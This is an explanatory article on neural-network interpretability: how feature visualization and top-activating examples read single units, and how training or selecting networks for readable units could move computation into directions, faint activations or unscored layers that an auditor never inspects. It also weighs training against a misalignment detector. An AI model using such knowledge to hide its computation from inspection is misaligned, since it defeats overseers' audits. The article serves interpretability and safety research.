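# Training Neural Networks to Look Interpretable: Goodhart's Law and Single-Unit Inspection

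## What is unit-by-unit inspection, and how could optimizing for it mislead?

Unit-by-unit inspection means examining the small parts of a neural network one at a time to see what each responds to. It belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside a network between input and output. Some trained networks have parts that people can read fairly easily, and others do not. Developers could train for readable parts, or prefer networks that have them, but readability might then stop being good evidence about what the network computes.

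### Layers, units and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons, each of which produces one number, called its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and in many networks replaces a negative total with zero (a step known as a ReLU). Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

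Most of the image networks in this literature are convolutional, so they run the same detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer of such a network as a cube of numbers. Two dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the detector, or channel. A channel's activation is therefore a map with one number for each position. The word "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a single channel.

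*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines "unit" broadly, as anything in the network that yields one number per input, including weighted combinations of neurons. For this subject it is more useful to reserve the word for single neurons, because someone who inspects neurons one at a time can miss a weighted combination of them. Such a combination is usually called a direction. If the units in a layer have activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, a direction with weights $v_1, \dots, v_n$ has the value $v_1a_1 + \dots + v_na_n$. Geometrically, each unit is one axis of a space, and a direction is an arrow that can point anywhere in it.

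A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve, a floppy ear or the gender of a word, that the network represents in one unit or along a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three possible definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and found it hard to give a satisfactory one, so some looseness in the term is unavoidable.

### Two ways of reading a unit

The simpler method is to run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on each input, and look at the inputs with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating examples. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the top nine images as a common choice. If all nine show dog heads, the natural guess is that the unit detects dog heads. The method also works for text. Its drawback is that many things occur together in real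 photographs, so when a unit responds to a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch matters.

Feature visualization avoids the dataset and synthesizes an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Write $f(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on an image $x$ (for a channel, $f$ combines the whole map into one number). The target is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

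There is no formula for the answer, so the procedure starts from random noise and climbs in small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The derivative shows how much the activation would change if each pixel's value rose slightly, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The weights stay frozen while the image changes, the reverse of training. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the same method in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, running a thousand steps per image. They apply it to convolutional networks and to vision transformers, a newer design that cuts an image into patches.

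Gradient ascent alone tends to produce noise that activates the unit but looks like nothing recognizable. Practitioners therefore maximize $f(x) - R(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the unit's activation and $R(x)$ penalizes rough images, or they shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, value the method because it separates what causes the activation from what only occurs alongside the cause. However, an image that maximizes a unit's activation doesn't show what the unit does at ordinary activation levels.

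### Polysemantic units and superposition

InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) rules out a subtle likeness between cats and cars as the explanation, because feature visualization shows whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Such units make a network hard to reason about, because when one unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

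One explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has units, by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues open with the case of five features in two dimensions. The arithmetic is easiest if the five directions sit evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and if activations may be negative. Each feature, when it is present alone at full strength, then produces these activations:

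| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 2 is polysemantic because it responds strongly to B and fairly strongly to C. The next layer can still detect B by computing 0.31 times unit 1 plus 0.95 times unit 2, which gives 1 for B, 0.31 for A or C, and −0.81 for D or E. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0.69 for B and zero for the other four. This fails when A and C appear together, because their contributions add to 0.62 and the detector outputs 0.31 even though B is absent. Superposition therefore causes little interference only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs and so seldom present together.

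Olah and colleagues describe the same pattern in InceptionV1. One layer has a unit that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that seem to be mainly dog detectors. As long as cars and dogs do not appear in the same picture, later layers can tell them apart.

### What an auditor hopes to learn, and what stays out of view

An auditor here is someone who has to judge whether a finished network is fit to use. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, so the auditor hopes that inspecting the units will show what the network learned, including shortcuts that no test triggered. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post based on conversations with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes a plan to examine the network before release, discard it if it has learned the wrong thing, and train another. The post also describes a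 practice game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the errors.

According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), judging a network from a picture of one unit assumes that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that its behaviour is typical of the network. Looking at pictures cannot establish that the unit is responsible for anything, so researchers test this with ablation, which means removing a unit or direction, or fixing it at its average, to see what changes in the network's output. If the network labels dogs as well as before after losing a unit whose picture shows a dog, the picture was a poor guide to how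 the network recognizes dogs.

Inspecting units one at a time also tends to cover only a small part of a network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the tens of thousands of neurons in a vision network as too much information for a person, and says even the hundreds of channels can be overwhelming. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 307,000 neurons according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, so someone who inspects a thousand of them has seen about a third of one percent. Inspecting all of them at one minute each would take an auditor more than 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

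Language models can now write the descriptions automatically, but nine top examples still omit a unit's weak and moderate activations. Inspection also leaves everything outside the inspected units unchecked, including directions in activation space, which are too numerous to list. A layer of $n$ units has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

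### Goodhart's law and the three claims

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Keith Hoskin reformulated it in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it a year later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone, which will get very tall players but miss some very good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy, so raising $M$ may raise the goal, the discrepancy or both. In an exception they call benign, the measure becomes less and less informative at the top of its range,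 but the goal keeps rising.

For single units, the measure is a readability score, which grades how understandable units appear. It can be based on human ratings, selectivity for one class of image, or a match between a unit's activity and a named concept, among other things. The goal is to understand what the network computes. The worry about optimizing such a score combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

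Training a network to have selective units will probably make its units more selective and so raise its score. But the score can rise whether or not the network becomes easier to understand.

A further claim is that the score stops tracking understanding. Testing this requires a separate measure, such as whether people who have studied the units can better predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. The score could stop tracking understanding even if every computation stayed where it was. For instance, the nine images that activate a unit most strongly might become uniform while its weaker responses stay as mixed as before.

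Relocation is the claim that a computation has moved to something the score doesn't examine. Suppose a score penalizes the cat-and-car neuron because its top examples mix categories. Training might give cars their own unit, which would help an auditor. Or it might spread the car feature over a hundred dog units, at a tenth of its former strength in each. The top nine examples for each unit would all be dogs, but a direction running through the hundred units would carry the car feature at full strength ($100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$). Evidence for relocation has to come from interventions. If the computation has moved, ablating the inspected units should damage it less than before, and ablating something the score doesn't examine should damage it more.

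### Penalties, architectures and selection

How strongly an interpretability score influences a network depends on how people use it. The most direct use is as a training penalty, where the network minimizes $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$. Here $P$ is large when units look messy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) raises the open question of whether the interpretability of neurons could serve as a training signal. This is technically easy in many cases because most of the tools in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust every weight that affects the score at every step.

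Designers can also make clean units more likely by changing the architecture of a layer, without adding a score to training. Ordinary activation functions already have some of this effect. Elhage and colleagues explain that without one, a researcher could transform a layer's axes and undo the change in the next set of weights. The network would behave identically but have different units, so there would be no reason to expect any single unit to match a feature. Applying a function such as ReLU to each unit separately makes those axes special, though it does not guarantee that features line up with them.

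Selection means training several networks, inspecting them, and keeping one that looks clean, without using the inspection in training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a March 2025 post, gives an example of why this might be safer than training against a test, in this case one for AI systems with the wrong goals. In the example, 10 systems in 100 are sound, and 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones pass the test. Nine sound and nine unsound systems pass, so a system that passes has a 50% probability of being sound. If the test is instead used as a penalty in training, and every unsound system that fails has a neighbour with almost the same weights that passes, training will probably just move each failure to its passing neighbour. The probability that a passing system is sound then falls back to around 10%.

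The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a guess about the path that gradient descent would take. For readable units, the argument depends on a corresponding assumption that a messy network has a close neighbour which scores well and does the same work just as obscurely. Selection can also optimize fairly hard, as when a team scores hundreds of candidates, uses the results to guide the next batch and keeps the highest scorer. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are better kept in reserve and others used in training.

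### Why no intent is needed

As early as 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues proposed using human feedback on a model's internal decision process, but warned that optimizing a model to look right in an interface could lead to "the model fooling us". Ordinary gradient descent could produce this result without the network planning to deceive anyone.

A training step that reduces the cat neuron's response to cars lowers the penalty $P$ but raises the task loss, because the network now mislabels some cars. Later steps change whichever weights reduce the task loss fastest. These can include weights that feed unpenalized units or produce responses too faint to register in the score, because the sum $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$ doesn't specify where a computation should happen. A penalty adds an incentive only for what it measures, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that gradient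 descent otherwise has no incentive to produce representations that people can read.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) classes overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. A curve that passes through every noisy data point fits those points perfectly but predicts new ones badly, and no deception is involved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the term "adversarial" for cases in which the trained system actively manipulates the measure, and treats the other forms of Goodhart's law separately. Similarly, a readability penalty can move computation out of the inspected units without any active manipulation. This requires only an unpenalized route that increases task loss less than making those units clear would.

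## How much does a clean visualization reveal about what a unit does?

A readability score can mislead only if a unit's visualization doesn't fully determine its behaviour. Feature visualization finds the input that activates a unit most strongly, which usually reveals little about how the unit responds to other inputs. This is true even of ordinary networks that haven't been trained to look readable.

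### Two units with the same extremes

Suppose two units each receive one number, $x$, between 0 and 1. The first computes $f(x) = x$ and the second computes $g(x) = x^{50}$. Both activations rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so searching for the inputs that minimize and maximize activation gives the same result for both. But at $x = 0.9$, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives about 0.005. The first unit exceeds half its maximum when $x$ is above 0.5, the second only when $x$ is above about 0.986. An auditor who saw only the peaks would label both units "large $x$" and could badly mispredict what one of them passes to the next layer.

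Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, use cases like this to define unreliability. They call a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same visualization but behave differently on relevant test data. The result depends on which data are relevant, because $f$ and $g$ would count as equivalent if every test input were either 0 or 1. They also show that people can build networks whose visualizations do not match the networks' behaviour on natural images.

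### What the theorems rule out

Suppose a user knows four facts about a unit: which input minimizes its activation, which input maximizes it, and the activation at each. The user then applies some fixed rule to predict the activation on every other input. One safe rule is to guess the midpoint every time. If $m$ is the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations and $r$ is the distance between them, Proposition 1 limits the error to half that distance:

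$$|f(x) - m| \le \tfrac{r}{2}.$$

If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, someone who always guesses 0.5 will never be off by more than 0.5, even without looking at the visualizations.

According to Theorem 1, no rule can guarantee an error below half the range for neural networks in general. For any unit and any rule, there is another function of the same kind that shares all four facts, but on which the rule is wrong by at least that much for some input. Theorem 2 shows that no rule can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether the activation on a new input is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

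The proof needs only two simple functions. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1, while the second rises to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both have a minimum at $x = 0$ and a maximum at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Any single prediction for that point is therefore off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help, since a single ReLU neuron computes the first function as $\text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ and a very small network computes the second.

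Geirhos and colleagues worked through ten kinds of function, from a complete black box to a constant:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict the activation, exactly or to a chosen accuracy? | Can the user tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize average error | No | No |
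| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight-line pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Apart from a few special cases, visualizations guarantee nothing about what a unit does. Convexity may only reduce the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter.

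These worst-case results establish that nearly every function has a misleading partner, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for gradient descent to learn. Estimating how often it does so would require knowing which functions training on realistic data tends to produce, and nobody has a good theory of that. The theorems also measure error at the single worst input, so a rule that was right about almost every photograph could still count as a failure. Visualizations might therefore work well on typical networks even without a guarantee, but the only way to find out is to test them on those networks.

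### How a trained network processes its own visualizations

Geirhos and colleagues made one such measurement on an unmodified InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. They used units in the last layer because we already know what each one is meant to detect, such as cats for the cat unit. If a visualization of the cat unit shows how the network recognizes cats, feeding that visualization into the network should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

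They compared activation patterns with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the units that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other. Raw correlations differ from layer to layer, so they rescaled them:

$$\text{normalized similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ compares photographs of a class with visualizations for that class, $s_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of the same class with each other, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs of different classes. A normalized similarity of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. For example, if the three correlations were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30 (invented numbers), the normalized similarity would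 be 0.1.

The test covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each. The normalized similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Visualizations may do badly only because they are strange images, as any strange image would. After a reviewer suggested this, the team recomputed the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one containing only objects outside the classes the network was trained to recognize. Photographs of the same class from these collections still resembled each other more than visualizations resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. Either strangeness is not the cause, or visualizations are much stranger than photographs of unfamiliar objects.

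Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from ten classes and the output units of one network, since researchers mostly use the method on hidden units. The scale is also hard to interpret in early layers, where two photographs of cats may share few edges or textures, so the two baselines may be close together. A picture full of whiskers and ears could accurately show what raises the cat unit's activation but show little of how the network recognizes an ordinary cat on a sofa, which is usually what matters to an auditor.

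### What top-activating examples leave out

Real photographs would pass this check because the network processes them like any other photograph. But top-activating examples also come from the extreme end of a unit's range. Nine images are the top 0.02% of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The theorems extend to this case, since two functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and differ everywhere else.

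Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a unit's description can also depend on which dataset supplies the examples. When they ran questions from the website Quora through BERT, a language model from 2018, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron's top examples from Wikipedia were sentences about historical events that began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Each list looked clean, so someone who had seen only one would have had no reason to doubt the description it suggested.

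The team then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, against 14% of 29 random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns. Both annotators also found a pattern for 82% of 33 random directions in the same space, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences was no evidence that the neuron was more meaningful than a random direction.

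Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and share a theme, even if the direction represents nothing in particular. Annotator error probably also contributed.

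The neurons in this experiment are the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a marker at the start of the sentence. The model does not apply a function such as ReLU to each number separately, so there was little reason for features to line up with individual neurons. Units that do pass through such a function might compare better with random directions, though relying on top examples has remained a concern even in language models built to have readable neurons.

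Looking at more examples is of limited help if they all come from the highest activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its method with two automatic ways of generating descriptions. One uses the top-activating samples, and earlier work found little benefit from using more than five or ten. The other draws 15 inputs at random, but only from the 1,000 highest activations. Selecting every image above an activation cutoff can also mislead, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026). When strong activations are rare, the images above the cutoff tend to have activations just over it, so a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them and change the unit's apparent meaning. The paper supports this with a mathematical argument and a two-dimensional simulation.

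### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether pictures help people predict the activations of hidden units. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and used reference images to pick the one that activated it strongly.

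In the first experiment, participants using feature visualizations were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With top-activating photographs, which the team had included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants scored only slightly higher on channels that researchers had singled out as especially readable than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The photographs may have helped more partly because they resembled the test images, which were also photographs.

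A score of 82% is consistent with Theorem 2. Under the theorem, a person's guesses can still be accurate for particular units, and most of the units that training produces may be ones for which they are. The task was also much easier than the one in the theorem, since each trial showed one image from the top of the range and one from the bottom.

If feature visualization isolates what causes an activation, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued, it should help people predict how the activation changes when part of an image is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a grey or coloured square over a different area, and asked which copy would activate a given unit more strongly. The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers.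 Participants with feature visualizations chose correctly about 68% of the time. Those with no reference images scored 60%, probably by guessing that the main object matters most. Participants with top-activating photographs or other kinds of reference image scored 66% to 67%, so feature visualizations offered no clear advantage over these alternatives.

Both experiments used images that activated the unit as strongly as possible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task with less extreme test images for two versions of the network ResNet-50. The reference images stayed the same, but the strong test image now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which means it still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of images did. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs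 as the guide and fell close to chance with feature visualizations.

This is the closest the human studies come to the example of $x$ and $x^{50}$. Participants could recognize what activated a unit most strongly but had little idea how the activation fell away from that peak. The activations formed one smooth hump that tapered off, so the harder images did not belong to a separate cluster with a different meaning. A unit's score on the easy task also did not reliably predict how far that score would fall on the harder one.

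Even scores on the easy tasks may overstate how well the method works. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have scored at chance, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could use the weakly activating references to rule out whichever test image resembled them. Scores can therefore partly reflect knowledge of what a unit ignores, which is useful but isn't the understanding they were supposed to measure.

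Better visualizations might improve these results. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an occlusion experiment with 174 participants in which the visualization method significantly affected accuracy, but only for units in the output layer. *VITAL* (2025) introduces another method and reports that it beat earlier ones in a user study. In part of that study, participants rated how well a visualization reflected a unit's top-activating images. Both the visualization and the images show what activates the unit most strongly, so a high rating doesn't test how the unit behaves at weaker activations.

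### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Visualizations are still useful. People who see them do better than people who see nothing, but the researchers who popularized the method wrote in 2017 that it would never give a complete understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other methods. For example, a picture of a dog's head suggests that the unit may respond to dogs' heads, which the researcher can then check by ablating the unit and by looking at photographs from its full range of activations.

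*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes images synthesized using a model that predicts how the human brain responds to video. The images were meant to activate the model's version of a brain region known to respond to faces. They looked like faces in run after run, so the method can recover a fact that neuroscientists had established independently. But the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by looking at them. That is sensible for illustration, but a researcher who already expects faces would be picking the image that best fits the expectation, so the chosen image is weaker evidence than the full set of runs.

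### Do larger models have more readable units?

There was some reason to hope that scale would solve the problem. A larger network has more units, so it might rely less on superposition and could represent each feature with its own unit. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on nine image networks with 6.8 million to 89 million adjustable weights, trained on about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks.

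Scores with photographs as the guide were around 80% for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to read than InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest, and the most recent designs scored slightly lower. Scores varied much more between units within a network than between networks. Geirhos and colleagues later looked for an explanation of this variation between units, using the scores of 84 units in InceptionV1. Their theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to read, and units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the visualization did tend to score higher. The correlation was modest, with an absolute value of 0.36, and a second measure of simplicity showed no relationship with the scores.

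The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues covers newer models, but it examines directions instead of units. It finds these directions with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time. Instead of doing the two-photograph task, participants clicked where they thought the feature was present in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from much broader data.

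On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger of the two label-trained models scored 86 and the four foundation models scored between 71 and 80. The foundation models were the same size as that label-trained model but learned differently, so size does not explain the gap. Readability did not correlate significantly with performance on other tasks, but with only six models, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

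Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of the foundation models, but it came last on the clicking task, and independent descriptions of its features agreed least. This matters for readability scores based on human ratings, because people's sense that they understood a feature was a poor guide to whether they did, even in models that nobody had trained to score well on such ratings.

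In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not produce readable units, and that developers would have to optimize for them explicitly. Human experiments are too slow and expensive for that. Testing every unit of InceptionV1 would have cost about $25,000, so the team released its data to help others build an automatic score. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) then introduced one that correlates well with the human results. Its abstract opens with "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". According to Colin and colleagues, the score replaces human judgments with a measure of how similar images look. If it grades only images from the two ends of a unit's range, training a network to raise it would leave the unit's behavior between those ends almost unconstrained.

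## Why could training or selecting for clean units move computation elsewhere?

With a readability penalty, gradient descent lowers a single total, $L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$, where $P$ is the penalty for messy units. A weight change that lowers $P$ without changing $L_{\text{task}}$ lowers $L$, whether or not it makes the network easier to understand. A change that raises $L_{\text{task}}$ also lowers $L$ if the rise is smaller than $\lambda$ times the fall in $P$.

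Besides relocation, training could clean up the cat-and-car neuron by giving cars their own unit or by making the network lose its ability to recognize cars. Suppose each of the three changes would lower $P$ by 1 and raise the task loss by the invented amounts below.

| Change | Rise in task loss | Change in $L$ if $\lambda = 0.1$ | Change in $L$ if $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars get their own unit | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.48 |
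| The car feature moves out of the score's reach | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| The network stops recognizing cars | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 |

Relocation gives the lowest total loss here, by 0.01. If it raised the task loss by 0.03 instead, giving cars their own unit would give the lowest total. With the stronger penalty, even losing the car feature altogether gives a lower total than leaving the neuron as it is. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may end up at a worse option that is closer.

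*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes a similar point about tests for misaligned AI systems. A bad system that fails the test may be close to one that passes, but training won't necessarily move from one to the other. If the failing system's original loss is 10 units lower, a reward of 1 unit for passing will change little. If both systems have the same original loss, the reward determines which one training favours. Computation is therefore most likely to move elsewhere when the task loss doesn't depend on how the network represents a feature.

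### Faint activations of the same unit

The feature may be able to stay in the unit. For example, suppose a unit's activation is $h = 10a + 0.1b$, where $a$ is 1 when an image contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is defined the same way for cars.

| Image contains | $a$ | $b$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A dog | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 10.1 |

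Every strongly activating image contains a dog. If a dataset has 500 dogs, 500 cars and only two images with both, the top nine examples will be those two images and seven images of dogs without cars. An auditor would reasonably label the unit "dog". The unit's response to cars stays hidden only if dogs and cars seldom appear together. With nine or more images of both, the top nine would all show a dog and a car, because those images produce an activation of 10.1, compared with 10 for a dog alone.

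The next layers can still recover $b$ exactly:

$$b = 10h - 100\,\text{ReLU}(h - 9) + 100\,\text{ReLU}(h - 10).$$

For an image with both a dog and a car, this gives $101 - 110 + 10 = 1$. For a dog alone it gives $100 - 100 + 0 = 0$, and for a car alone, 1. The car feature would also have little effect on a score that used the unit's whole range. If dogs and cars were independent and equally common, cars would account for about one ten-thousandth of the variance in $h$.

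This code is fragile because an error of 0.05 in $h$ is enough to obscure the difference between a car and no car. In a real network, the response to dogs might vary between 8 and 12, and $h$ alone would no longer determine $b$. The network would then need another unit to track the dog response so that a later layer could subtract it. Some architectures make faint signals easier to use by rescaling a whole layer's activations. This was a concern with a step called LayerNorm in language models designed to have readable neurons.

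### Directions across units

A feature can also lie along a direction that runs through many units. How easily training can move it there depends on what stands between one set of weights and the next. If nothing does, the move is free. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weights before and after a layer with no activation function, and let $M$ be any invertible matrix. Then

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)x.$$

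This is the change of axes that Elhage and colleagues described. The units' activations become $MW_1x$, but the output stays the same.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much freedom this leaves in networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. In one demonstration, the network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task as well as any others but made the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

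A transformation that leaves the network's computation unchanged can help an auditor. If features lie at an angle to the units, the right $M$ would line them up. But a score can also rise when the features are no better aligned. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) counted how many units matched a named concept, then rotated the axes at random and counted again. The rotation changed what counted as a unit but not what the network computed. The count fell in an ordinary ResNet-50, whose layers end in a ReLU. It stayed about the same in a version without that ReLU, and rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units than the ordinary one. A random rotation is unlikely to have aligned ConvNeXt's features with its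 units, so the higher count probably reflects a quirk of the score.

A ReLU removes most of this freedom. Suppose two units have totals of 3 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If we first mix the units by taking their sum and difference and dividing each by $\sqrt{2}$, we get 1.41 and 2.83, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because both are positive. When we then undo the mixture, the next layer receives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0.

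Training can still change any ReLU network in two ways without changing its output. It can reorder the units, or it can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), reordering works with any activation function, but this rescaling fails for other common choices such as the sigmoid and tanh. Neither change affects which images activate a unit most strongly. Rescaling can still defeat a poorly designed penalty, such as one on the total size of the activations. Dividing every activation by 100 and multiplying the next weights by 100 would cut that penalty by 99% without making any unit clearer or moving any computation.

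*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that every architecture has networks for which reordering and rescaling units are the only changes that leave the function exactly the same, but that other networks allow more. For instance, if the constants are large enough to keep several units' totals positive on every input, the ReLU leaves those totals unchanged, and training can mix the units as freely as in a linear layer.

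Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze it and all the layers before it, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. Accuracy recovered much better after random reordering and rescaling of the units than after a random rotation, which isn't compatible with a ReLU. However, training with a readability penalty wouldn't mix the units at random. Gradient descent could move toward a mixture that reduces accuracy only slightly.

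Braun and colleagues showed that such a search can greatly change a network's hidden activations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then optimized its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set. The network's behaviour could still change on other inputs, but a penalized network only has to preserve its performance, not its exact function. The experiment leaves open whether a readability penalty would push features into mixed directions. Researchers have since looked for this effect in image classifiers.

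### Units and layers that the score leaves out

Most penalties cover only part of a network, so if a developer scores one layer, the network can compute a feature in another. Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a feature can bypass the inspected units. Skip connections do restrict the free transformations, however. Godfrey and colleagues point out that layers joined by these connections must all use the same $M$, since otherwise the network would add activations that use different axes.

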